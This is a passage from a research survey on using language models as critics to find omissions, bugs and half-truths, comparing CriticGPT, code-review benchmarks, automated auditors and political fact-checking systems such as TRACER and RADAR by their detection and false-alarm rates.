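*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's next critic, which was trained to critique computer code and rewarded for critiques that people preferred. This critic drew attention to the problem of invented faults. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks and confirmed that good answers are harder to criticise well than poor ones. It also found that GPT-4 could grade critiques reliably only when it had a human-checked critique to compare them with.

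Since 2025, researchers have tested more directly whether models can list what a long answer lacks. Dejl and colleagues used source texts that contradict one another and answers that reflect only some of them, so they knew roughly what each answer left out. They tested their single prompt for listing missing facts against the statement-by-statement comparison and a third method, which turns the sources into questions and compares the replies found in the sources with those found in the answer. People checked the results for 50 answers and judged the single prompt's lists fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for the statement method.

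That lead shrank in the larger automatic test, which checked whether each method's completeness scores fitted what the researchers knew about the answers. The scores fitted 85% of the time for the best version of the single prompt and 81% for the best question method. With long sources, the single prompt sometimes failed to detect that an answer had covered a fact in different words. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, both methods ranked the same model first, but the prompt gave that model's answers 0.83 for completeness and the question method gave them 0.71. A completeness score therefore means little unless the reader knows how finely the method divides the sources. These tests show that models can list missing facts fairly accurately when they have the sources, but no readers used the lists to judge anything.

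When the text is much longer, as with scientific papers, models can raise far more points than human reviewers do. *GoodPoint* (2026) counted an average of 5.66 separate points in human reviewers' feedback, compared with 10.79 from Gemini 3 Flash and 20.72 from GPT-5.2. Models repeatedly overlooked details that the paper under review already addressed. An author can dismiss such an objection by pointing to the right page, but checking twenty objections takes a long time. Two models trained on authors' responses to reviews averaged only 4.15 and 5.71 points, which is closer to the human figure, but they may miss more.

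A stricter test is to delete something from a complete text and check whether the critic notices. This is the planted-flaw test from 2022, limited to omissions. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes C2-Faith, a benchmark that applies this test to reasoning steps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that, for clinical notes, model judges do much worse on omissions than on added or altered content.

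A critic can also look for gaps in the standard it applies. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing scoring checklists, has a model write an answer that satisfies every item on the checklist and then name what the answer still lacks. Anything the model names is presumably missing from the checklist too. The prompt calls for specific facts, figures, caveats and safety issues, and rules out complaints such as "the response could be more thorough", much as the 2022 instructions did for human labellers.

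A specific omission can still be immaterial, and recent work on severity suggests that the many minor points raised in 2022 are a problem for scoring as well as for readers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts reviewed answers to questions about scholarly papers, and all ten raised incompleteness unprompted. The study found that a subtle omission can do as much harm as a large one, because the answer still looks informative enough. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes work by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered most low-stakes points, such as administrative ones, but often left out emergency referrals and warnings about unsafe treatments. The review argues that a missing safety-critical point should cap the whole score. If the score were simply the share of points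 covered, an answer with nineteen of twenty points would get 95% even if it left out the advice to call an ambulance.

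## False alarms from critics that are asked to find fault

OpenAI's 2022 experiment left its summary critic's false-alarm rate unknown. The company tried to measure false alarms with its next critic, CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained to review computer code. A bug is a different kind of fault from a fact missing from a text, but the team recorded both real and invented objections, and later studies of other material have found much the same trade-off between the two.

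### Training on inserted bugs

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and returns a list of comments, each tied to a passage quoted from the answer. To produce training material, paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python. They then described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. They also tried to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

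The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. OpenAI trained a "reward model" to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model would score highly.

Planting bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Without a known bug to refer to, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automatic tests. But training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to overlook kinds of error that were rare among them, and on naturally occurring bugs its basic version could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. A prose critic trained on planted omissions might likewise learn to find only the omissions that people think to plant.

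### Nitpicks and invented problems

Raters compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them, and scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions. They scored whether the critique pointed out the known bug and how comprehensive it was, meaning whether it missed any clear and severe problem. To measure false alarms, they also scored whether it contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one "fake problem" (a bug that did not exist). A nitpick resembles an immaterial omission, because the complaint may be accurate and still not matter.

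One critique from CriticGPT included both a real fault and a nitpick. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked only whether the file's path began with those characters. The critique correctly identified this as a security hole, because files in any folder whose name starts with "safedir" would also pass. It also listed as a fault that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for a way to write to them.

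The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. On planted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more than these reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The advantage was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that a contractor had already noticed:

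| Reviewer | How often raters preferred it to a human alone | Comprehensiveness | Nitpicks and invented problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | (baseline) | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | Higher | Most of the three |
| Human with CriticGPT | 60.4% | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The difference between the two percentages is not statistically significant. People contributed to the team mainly by filtering. They started from CriticGPT's comments and often kept them unchanged or deleted them, but less often wrote new ones. As a result, the teams raised fewer false objections than CriticGPT did at a similar level of comprehensiveness. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and invented bugs was still quite high. The false-alarm comparison is less certain than the comparison of bugs caught, because raters agreed less about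 what counted as a nitpick than about whether a critique named a known bug.

Finding more bugs did not always lead to better verdicts. In a separate test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The team suspected this was because the model had made many attempts at each problem to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

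### Why longer lists contain more of both

Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. The team built a search procedure to control this trade-off. It makes the critic start a comment by quoting part of the answer, and collects four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, has the critic extend each in four ways, and does this three times, for a total of 28 critiques. It then chooses the critique with the highest value of

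reward score + *b* × number of quoted passages,

where *b* is a bonus for length. Suppose that a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. If *b* is 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If *b* is 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The settings that the team tried gave CriticGPT between two and five comments on average, and most of the reported results use four. They did not know which setting was best for training an assistant, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of training data for each one.

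To see why length has this effect, suppose that each objection has a 30% chance of being real, independent of the others, and takes three minutes to check.

| Objections | Real ones expected | False ones expected | Chance of at least one real | Chance of at least one false | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% | 70% | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 76% | 99% | 12 minutes |
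| 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 94% | over 99% | 24 minutes |

The critic is equally precise at every length, and each real fault takes ten minutes of the reader's time. But the longer list will look worse if raters score only whether a critique contains at least one invented problem, as the CriticGPT raters did.

Real critics probably do worse than this as the list grows, because they run out of good objections or repeat themselves. If the eighth objection has only a 10% chance of being real, finding a fault at that point takes 30 minutes on average. A reader willing to spend 15 minutes per fault should stop once the chance falls below 20%.

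*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between finding more problems and raising more false alarms on 1,000 real proposals to change software, half of which needed no substantive correction. It compared two review tools running on the same model, DeepSeek-R1. PR-Review, which uses a carefully written prompt, made 1.66 comments per proposal and found 25.5% of the known problems. Hybrid-Review, which also gives the model warnings from conventional code-scanning software, made 7.95 comments per proposal and found 28.4%. Hybrid-Review thus made nearly five times as many comments to find about three percentage points more of the known problems, and its precision was 3.3%, compared with 14.6% for PR-Review.

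Those precision figures may be somewhat too low, because the benchmark counts a comment as false if it matches nothing the human reviewers raised. Zeng and colleagues also read 100 of PR-Review's false alarms about how the code behaved. In 48, the model had ignored the surrounding code, and in 17 it had treated a large change as a risk in itself. Another 16 were too vague to act on, such as advice to "verify" new logic without naming anything wrong with it.

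### Criticism on request

The fact that a critic objects is sometimes no evidence of a fault. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models to review short statistical claims, some valid and others containing a number that the described study could not have produced. All six models criticised every valid claim, a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The models differed in whether they named the actual flaw. Pradhan and Goley counted a review as correct only if it identified the specific impossible number, not if it raised general concerns.

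| Subject of the claim | Impossible statistic | Reviews naming it, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | A margin of error 0.03 points either side of the estimate, from a sample of 2,400 | 95% to 100% |
| Disease prevalence | A correlation of 0.97, when the highest published values are about 0.87 | 20% to 97% |
| Advertising returns | A *p*-value of 0.00003, when the study's design allows nothing below about 0.00029 | 0% to 23% |

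The advertising claim is the most worrying case for a reader. Even the best model, GPT-5.4, named the real flaw in fewer than a quarter of its reviews, and every review of a valid claim contained some complaint. A reader who could not judge the statistics could not have told the useful reviews from the useless ones.

The critics also failed to apply their knowledge when the task changed. In a group conversation where an analyst disagreed with three other sources, the models gave the analyst's estimate almost as much weight when its statistics were impossible as when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley then added a checklist of the statistical errors to look for. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (adopting the analyst's figure), the checklist reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39, but it also reduced reliance on valid ones by 0.18. Qwen 32B relied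 more on both kinds after the checklist was added.

Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism. That seems slightly too strong for GPT-5.4, whose reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.22 while its reliance on valid ones fell by only 0.04. But every model that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied at least a little less on the valid ones.

### Detection rates beside false-alarm rates

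*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports both rates for an automated auditor, a model that reads another model's work and decides whether to block it. The main experiment used short Python programs that had passed the tests their author could see. Of these, 110 failed a further set of hidden tests and 150 passed. The auditor read each program several times, and a program counted as flagged if the auditor found a problem serious enough to block it on any reading. Later experiments used scientific code and tables of data with planted faults.

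| Material | Readings | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Short programs, three models pooled | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, auditor given the whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, auditor given the relevant step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Data tables | 4 | 46.4% | 2.9% |

The scientific code shows how a critic can raise false alarms about omissions. Each program carried out one step of a larger problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the auditor sometimes objected that correct code left the rest of the problem unsolved. Rewriting the instructions around the single step, with the programs unchanged, nearly halved the false alarms, from 68.7% to 36.0%, but also lowered detection by about 15 points. A critic of a summary could make the same mistake if its instructions don't say what the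 summary was supposed to cover.

Asking directly for gaps also increases false alarms. On the short programs, Dong added one sentence to the auditor's rules, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. Detection rose by 30.9 points and false alarms by 20.7.

Some apparent false alarms turned out to be correct. In a test on reports of scientific results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports that Dong had built to be sound. A closer reading found that eight of the 12 did contain defects introduced when the reports were built, such as a false statement about where a number came from. If those eight had been sound, the measured false-alarm rate would have been about 5% instead of 16%. This problem probably affects critics that look for omissions more, because it is hard to certify that a text leaves out nothing important.

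An unusual limitation of Dong's study is that an AI agent designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the experiments under Dong's direction, and no human rated anything. The figures for programs are more reliable than the judgements about individual findings, because hidden tests determined which programs were defective.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied material closer to ordinary writing. Software projects now often include files of plain-prose instructions for AI coding agents. Coders validated 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about such files. Three AI reviewers, each with access to the full project, together found 6.9% of these concerns. OpenCode found 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Of the 648 concerns about missing content, the best AI reviewer found 27.

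This test of agreement with humans is strict because it gives no credit for a valid objection that no human had made, and each AI reviewer had only one attempt. Yang and colleagues left precision to later work, so they report no false-alarm rate to compare with these detection rates. They give examples of reviews that were worse than no review. In one, a human reviewer caught a file's reference to a folder that did not exist, but OpenCode praised the folder structure as correct.

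Comments already posted on these projects suggest that AI reviewers focus more on presentation and less on omissions than human reviewers do. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments, while spelling, formatting and layout accounted for 2.8% of human comments and 19.0% of AI comments.

### What reduces false alarms

An obvious remedy is to let the critic report that nothing is wrong, or nothing serious. Dong's auditors could do something similar by grading a finding as advisory instead of blocking. When every finding counted, one auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a detection rate of 59.1% and a false-alarm rate of 34.0%. Counting only its blocking findings cut the false-alarm rate to 3.3%, but it also cut the detection rate to 3.6%, a slightly larger proportional drop. The same change made little difference to either rate for the auditor in the table above.

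Codex's reviews of instruction files suggest the same thing. Nearly a third of them were brief dismissals that did not address the file's content, and Codex found the fewest of the concerns that humans raised. Neither study tested the same critic with and without permission to pass a text, so the effect of permission alone is uncertain. Some debate experiments also let critics agree with an answer, but in those a judge sees the critic's argument as well as its verdict.

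Using a separate model to decide whether a text needs a critique could also suppress good critiques. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell code with planted bugs from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, and a system that ran this classifier first would have discarded those critiques.

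Scoring critiques before anyone reads them seems more promising, and CriticGPT's search procedure works this way. The team also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

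The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and the contractors had read the objection. The 24% also means that about three in four objections revealed nothing that serious. Putting the critiques with the highest reward scores first raised the chance of finding a real problem and lowered the rate of invented ones. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT more comprehensive but never very precise, so scoring could not fully make up for a weaker critic.

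Pooling several independent reviews can help because one review misses much of what another finds. Zeng and colleagues ran the same model five times and found that only 27 known problems turned up in all five runs. The effect on false alarms depends on how the reviews are combined. Dong accepted a flag from any reading, so false alarms accumulated along with real finds. After eight readings of the short programs, a flag was 1.9 times as likely on a defective program as on a correct one. After twenty readings from three models, it was only 1.3 times as likely. Such a weak signal is of little use where faults are rare, as they may be in clinical notes.

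Zeng and colleagues instead had a model merge the reviews into one report and discard points that looked wrong. Merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the detection rate from 13.9% to 30.4% and F1 from 15.3 to 21.9. Precision, calculated from those scores, stayed at about 17%, so the average comment was no less reliable. But the number of false comments per proposal rose from about 0.65 to 1.4, which gave readers more to check.

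Most of the gain came from the first five reviews. Five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly higher F1 than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (20.5 against 19.4) and cost less (about 0.37 cents per proposal against 0.59 cents). The reviews can run at the same time, so merging five added only about 13 seconds to the 39 seconds a single review takes.

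## Finding the missing context behind political half-truths

A critic of a political claim has to find its own evidence, whereas critics of summaries and code can usually work from a source text or a specification. A research group centred on the National University of Singapore has built two systems for checking political claims. TRACER (2025) adds an omission check to an existing fact-checker, and RADAR (2026) stages a debate between two models.

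### A benchmark made from journalists' fact-checks

Tang and colleagues built their benchmark, PolitiFact-Hidden, from 14,994 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already investigated. They merged PolitiFact's six-level rating scale into three labels.

| Label | PolitiFact ratings it covers | Claims in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 93 |
| Half-true | Mostly True, Half True | 406 |
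| False | Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire | 1,501 |

These labels only roughly match the idea of a half-truth. PolitiFact uses "Mostly False" for a statement that has an element of truth but "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression". That is close to the definition of a half-truth, but the benchmark counts such claims as "false", so a system that correctly spots a material omission can lose points for it.

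Three-quarters of the test claims are false, so a program that always answered "false" would be right 75% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide, and the F1 score for half-true claims is more useful.

Tang and colleagues took the evidence from PolitiFact's own articles, removing the paragraphs that explain the ruling so as not to give away the answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each evidence sentence as "presented" if the claim states or clearly implies it, or "hidden" if it is relevant but absent from the claim. When people checked 50 of these labels, they agreed with 88%. The model also used the ruling to write the claim's "intent", the conclusion the speaker wants people to draw.

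### How TRACER rechecks a claim

TRACER starts from an ordinary fact-checker's verdict and written reasons, and it mainly targets claims that the fact-checker called true. One such claim was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." HiSS, a fact-checker that splits a claim into smaller claims and tests each one, called it true because bills had risen.

TRACER first sorts the evidence into presented and hidden sentences, using a small classifier that matched the benchmark's labels 94% of the time. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained on the benchmark's intents then writes out what the claim implies. For this claim, it inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies for the rise.

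Next, a model lists the assumptions that this conclusion needs in addition to the claim. For the utility bills, one such assumption might be that prices rose unusually fast under Obama. For each assumption, the model judges whether the implied conclusion would be less likely if the assumption were false. If so, TRACER searches the hidden evidence for sentences that support or contradict the assumption. It found that electricity rates had risen considerably faster under Bush, and that the trends under the two presidents were broadly similar.

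Finally, a model reads this evidence alongside the original reasons and chooses a new verdict, which in this case was half-true. If TRACER finds no hidden evidence that matters, it keeps the first verdict.

Testing the assumptions is an automatic way to check whether an omission is material. Tang and colleagues measured the test's effect by adding TRACER's parts to HiSS one at a time.

| Version | Half-true F1 | Macro-F1 |
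|---|---|---|
| HiSS alone | 44.4 | 59.4 |
| Adding the implied conclusion | 50.9 | 64.7 |
| Adding its assumptions, all treated as important | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Keeping only assumptions that affect the conclusion | 60.5 | 65.7 |

Treating every assumption as important found more half-truths but also produced more false alarms, which lowered macro-F1 by three points. The materiality test recovered those three points and added one more, while lowering half-true F1 by less than a point. This is a much better tradeoff than one of Dong's code auditors achieved by counting only its serious findings.

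### TRACER's gains depend on complete evidence

TRACER raised HiSS's detection rate for half-truths from 37.9% to 66.8% and its precision slightly, from 53.7% to 55.3%. HiSS correctly flagged about 117 more of the 406 half-true test claims, but also wrongly flagged about 87 more claims that were not half-true. TRACER also helped a simpler fact-checker, a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step before answering. The prompt's detection rate rose from 63.8% to 79.3%, and its half-true F1 rose from 52.8 to 60.2. Both fact-checkers caught more half-truths without getting worse on true claims, where F1 rose a little.

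The 16-point gain in F1 for HiSS partly reflects a weak starting point, since HiSS ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in that test. When the group later ran it on GPT-4o-mini, its score rose about ten points, from 51.2 without TRACER to 61.5 with it. All the assisted versions scored close to 60, whatever they started from.

A more serious limitation is that TRACER received all the evidence in PolitiFact's article. A journalist had already identified what the claim omitted and gathered the facts to show it, and TRACER had to pick those facts out of the article. The experiment therefore measures how well a system recognises missing context that someone else has found. It gives little evidence of how well the system would handle a new claim that no journalist has investigated.

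TRACER also assumes that each claim has one clear implied conclusion. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that real claims can be vague or imply several things at once. If TRACER infers the wrong implication, it will test the evidence against a belief that few readers hold.

### A Politician, a Scientist and a judge

In *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had RADAR search the benchmark's collection of 41,952 documents for the 20 passages most similar to the claim, instead of giving it the evidence the journalist selected. Both debaters and the judge see the same 20 passages. Some are irrelevant, and the crucial one may be missing.

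One debater plays a "Politician", told to build the strongest case the evidence allows for the claim. The other plays a "Scientist", told to look for missing context, weak support and selective framing. They give opening statements, rebuttals and closing statements. The judge then calls the claim true, half-true or false and gives a reason.

The debaters are less opposed than their roles suggest. The prompt for the opening statement lets each one support or oppose the claim, so the Politician can concede. Neither model is rewarded for winning, because the team only prompted the models without training them, so the economists' argument for disclosure does not apply. The judge's prompt also includes criteria that are odd for a fact-checker, such as whether the claim fits "common sense and universal human values" and how it would affect families and communities. Neither helps to decide whether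 an omission is material.

RADAR can end a debate early to save money. After each round, the judge model estimates the probability that the debate should stop, the probability that it should continue, and the probability of each verdict. The system then calculates

*s* = *p*(stop) − *p*(continue), and

*c* = the highest of *p*(true), *p*(half-true) and *p*(false).

The debate stops early only if *s* and *c* both reach set thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 for *s* and 0.9 for *c*, and the judge gives "stop" a probability of 0.7 and "continue" 0.3. Then *s* is 0.4, which is high enough. But if the judge gives "half-true" a probability of 0.55 and "true" 0.40, *c* is only 0.55 and the debate continues. The threshold for *c* is mainly for half-truths, because a judge may favor stopping while its probabilities are still split between "true" and "half-true".

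Tang and colleagues chose the thresholds for each model using 1,000 claims kept separate from the test set. The thresholds in the example were for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Those for Meta's similarly small Llama 3 8B were −0.15 and 0.7, so its debates could stop even when the judge leaned slightly towards continuing. As a result, 846 of the 2,000 Llama debates ended after one round, compared with 104 of the Qwen debates.

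### RADAR's results against an ordinary debate

In the main test, every system ran on GPT-4o-mini. "One agent" is RADAR without the exchange between debaters, and FIRE is a fact-checker that alternates between searching for evidence and checking the claim.

| System | Evidence | Half-true F1 | True F1 | False F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | Retrieved | 34.1 | 30.7 | 75.9 | 60.3% |
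| Debate-to-Detect | Retrieved | 39.7 | 36.3 | 76.5 | 63.0% |
| One agent | Retrieved | 41.5 | 41.2 | 70.2 | 58.4% |
| RADAR | Retrieved | 56.5 | 45.6 | 87.6 | 77.7% |
| One agent | Complete | 51.1 | 57.6 | 78.6 | 68.7% |
| HiSS with TRACER | Complete | 61.5 | 49.1 | 86.5 | 77.8% |
| RADAR | Complete | 61.1 | 59.3 | 92.0 | 83.6% |

With retrieved evidence, RADAR's F1 score on half-true claims was 15 points higher than a single agent's and almost 17 points higher than that of Debate-to-Detect, an ordinary pro-and-con debate. Results were similar with Llama and Qwen, where RADAR's half-true scores were 56.7 and 54.9. But the three other methods tested with retrieved evidence were all less accurate than a program that always answers "false", and RADAR was more accurate than that program by less than three points.

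When both systems had complete evidence, RADAR was no better at half-truths than HiSS with TRACER, although it did better on true and false claims. The team did not run TRACER on retrieved passages, so it is unclear whether a debate handles incomplete evidence better than a step-by-step check does, or only better than the weaker systems in the table.

*Debate-to-Detect* is also a somewhat unfair comparison, because Han, Zheng and Tang (2025) designed it to sort news items into real and fake. Four debaters argue for each side, and five judges each score one quality: factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity or ethics. Each judge divides seven points between the sides. The total of 35 is odd, so the sides cannot tie and every item is labelled real or fake.

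The system works well for the sorting it was designed to do. On two collections of news items, its F1 was about 82, compared with about 67 for a single GPT-4o prompt and 75 to 77 for a simpler debate with two debaters. But its scoring has no verdict for a story that is both accurate and misleading. The RADAR paper doesn't explain how its team got half-true verdicts from this scoring, so some of the 17-point gap probably reflects the system's poor fit with the task.

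A fairer comparison kept RADAR's structure and changed only the roles. An "Advocate" had to support the claim and a "Critic" had to oppose it as false or misleading. With retrieved evidence, this version had a macro-F1 of 56.4, compared with 62.3 for RADAR's own Politician and Scientist roles.

One of the team's smaller tests raises doubts about where RADAR's advantage comes from. On 150 claims, 50 with each label, a single Llama agent scored a half-true F1 of 60.0 and the two-agent debate scored 60.2. The debate did much better on false claims (81.5 against 70.7) but worse on true ones (46.8 against 53.9). On the full test set, debate had raised the same model's half-true F1 from 44.8 to 56.7.

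A likely explanation is that a single agent labels many false claims as half-true. This lowers its half-true precision a lot when 75% of the claims are false, and less when only a third are. If so, much of RADAR's headline gain comes from recognising falsehoods rather than noticing omissions. The sample is too small to settle the question. In another test on the sampled claims, the debate's accuracy with 20 passages was 70%, compared with 64% here, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

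### The Klitschko medal

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, a boxing fan page with nearly 800,000 followers posted that Wladimir Klitschko "has auctioned off" his 1996 Olympic gold medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. The retired Ukrainian boxer did auction the medal for that purpose, raising $1 million, but he did it in March 2012. McCarthy (2022) reported for PolitiFact, in *Ukrainian boxing star auctioned Olympic gold medal in 2012*, that a boxing website had posted an accurate tribute four days earlier that included the year. Later posts, including the fan page's, left the year out, and some commenters thought the auction was a response to the war. PolitiFact rated the claim half true.

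Tang and colleagues ran this claim through three set-ups. A single agent noted that Klitschko had sold the medal in 2012, found no evidence against the claim and called it true.

In the pro-and-con debate, the critic pointed out that the sale took place in 2012 and had no connection to the 2022 war. The advocate replied that the sale still helped children. The critic then argued that linking the sale to the war was misleading. The judge ruled the claim true anyway, reasoning that it was factually accurate.

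In RADAR's debate, the Scientist made nearly the same points. The Politician defended the gesture at first, but conceded in closing that the framing affects how people remember it. This time the judge ruled the claim half-true because the implied timing was misleading.

All three set-ups, even the single agent, stated the missing date. The ordinary debate failed at the last step. Its critic supplied the fact and explained why it mattered, but its judge assessed only whether the sentence was accurate, even though it was allowed to answer "half-true". A better critic would not obviously have helped. Similarly, when Han and colleagues changed the model used at each stage of their own debates, the judge's model mattered most. A weaker judge lowered F1 by almost seven points, and a stronger one raised it by three.

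A single transcript cannot show what changed the verdict in RADAR's version. The Politician's concession may have persuaded the judge, the wording of the roles may have led it to consider framing, or the change may have been luck. The team also picked this example to show RADAR succeeding. All the judges were models, and people who already have opinions about a disputed claim may respond differently.

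### True claims and the cost of debate

For the systems running on Qwen, Tang and colleagues published a full count of right and wrong verdicts.

| System | Half-truths found, of 406 | Half-true verdicts that were correct | True claims called half-true, of 93 | True claims called false, of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 126 (31%) | 33% | 9 | 11 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 175 (43%) | 39% | 39 | 21 |
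| RADAR | 260 (64%) | 48% | 31 | 9 |

RADAR found twice as many half-truths as FIRE, but it also called a third of the true claims half-true. The team attributes this to the opposing debater sometimes raising minor counterpoints to a true claim and the judge giving them too much weight. CriticGPT's nitpicks caused a similar problem in code review. FIRE rarely makes this mistake, largely because it calls so many claims true, including 155 of the half-truths.

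These false alarms would matter more in a collection with more true claims than the test set, where fewer than one in twenty are true. If an editor ran RADAR on 900 true claims and 100 half-true ones, then at the rates in the table, it would find 64 of the half-truths and wrongly label 300 true claims as half-true. Only about 18% of its half-true verdicts would be correct.

Adding more debaters lowered performance. Tang and colleagues tried a third, a "Journalist" who speaks first and sets out the strongest evidence, and then a fourth, an expert in the claim's subject. On the 150 sampled claims, F1 for true claims fell from 46.8 with two debaters to 30.0 with three and 34.9 with four. Accuracy fell from 64% to 58% and 59%, below the 61% a single agent achieved. The team attributes the drop to redundant and conflicting arguments.

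Debate also uses more tokens (fragments of words) than a simpler check, though RADAR uses fewer than the older debate system. The table gives the average number each system used per claim.

| System | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 755 | 1,026 |
| RADAR, stopping early | 1,551 | 1,724 |
| RADAR, always three rounds | 1,835 | 1,752 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 2,483 | 3,687 |

RADAR used about twice as many tokens as FIRE with Llama and 1.7 times as many with Qwen. Stopping early saved 15% with Llama but less than 2% with Qwen, since 1,893 of the 2,000 Qwen debates ran to the third round. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. The paper gives no token count for the single agent, so it is unclear how many extra tokens adding an opponent requires.

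Many of RADAR's remaining mistakes have little to do with omissions. The team read 50 of its wrong verdicts and found that in 28 the system had ignored an explicit limit in the claim, such as a date, a range of percentages or a particular group of people. A critic who looks only for missing context would not fix these errors. In another 15 verdicts, the debaters changed how they interpreted a key term from one round to the next. In five, the system assigned responsibility wrongly, for example by treating a local action as a national outcome.

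### Context that the search did not find

RADAR's debaters must all argue from the same retrieved passages. This stops either side from hiding evidence, but it also stops them from supplying context that the search missed. If none of the 20 passages had mentioned when Klitschko sold his medal, the Scientist could at most have complained that the date was unknown, and the judge would have had no reason to think the sale was ten years earlier.

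RADAR detected half-truths much better when it had more evidence. In the small sample, its half-true F1 rose from 41.8 with one retrieved passage to 54.8 with five and 61.5 with twenty. This gain of almost 20 points is larger than the 15 points that debate added in the main test, although the two tests used different sets of claims. More debate only partly made up for missing evidence. When the evidence was incomplete, macro-F1 improved from one round of debate to three and hardly changed after that.

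Searching is also easier in this benchmark than in practice, because the system draws on a fixed collection of documents assembled for fact-checking. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence is scattered, changes over time and may conflict. They also tested RADAR on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with evidence from the open web. RADAR's F1 for the category closest to half-true was only 23.8, though this was better than Debate-to-Detect (19.4) and FIRE (7.3). The category is not an exact match, because it combines cherry-picked claims with claims on which the evidence conflicts.

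Giving a model search tools may not be enough to solve the problem. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) concludes that even models that can reason and search the web need curated context, which here means summaries of PolitiFact's own fact-checks on the subject. The model therefore again benefits from work a journalist has done.

To avoid having to search for missing context, researchers can study texts for which it is already known. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) does this by comparing news previews with their full articles. It keeps only previews that a reader cannot interpret properly without knowing, for example, why an event happened or what may follow.

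### Writing out the missing fact

TRACER selects existing sentences relevant to a claim, and RADAR has the debaters describe what is missing. In *Latent Causal Void* (LCV), Li, Jian and colleagues (2026) instead have a model write out the missing fact for each sentence. A second program then uses these facts to decide whether a news item is misinformation.

For each item, LCV finds the three most similar mainstream news articles from the previous seven days. For every pairing of a sentence in the item with one of these articles, Llama 3.1 8B writes a phrase of at most 16 tokens stating a fact that is in the article but not in the sentence, or reports that there is none. A trained network then uses the sentences, articles and phrases to classify the item as real or misinformation.

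In one example, a headline presented a mayor's speech as the cause of street protests. The sentences were consistent with one another, and none of the three articles contradicted them, but the articles added that the city had a budget crisis, that stalled union negotiations had set off the protests, and that the two sides later reached a tentative agreement. With these facts written out, LCV's verdict changed from weakly "real" to confidently "fake".

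The strongest earlier system, OmiGraph, tries to infer the purpose of an omission. In an example from *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a story left out Chicago's official position on city policies and police autonomy. OmiGraph detected the omission and inferred that the story was obscuring the policy background. According to Li and colleagues, OmiGraph passes on only a category for each omission, whereas LCV keeps the content of the missing fact.

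| Version | Macro-F1, English | Macro-F1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| OmiGraph | 76.1 | 85.9 |
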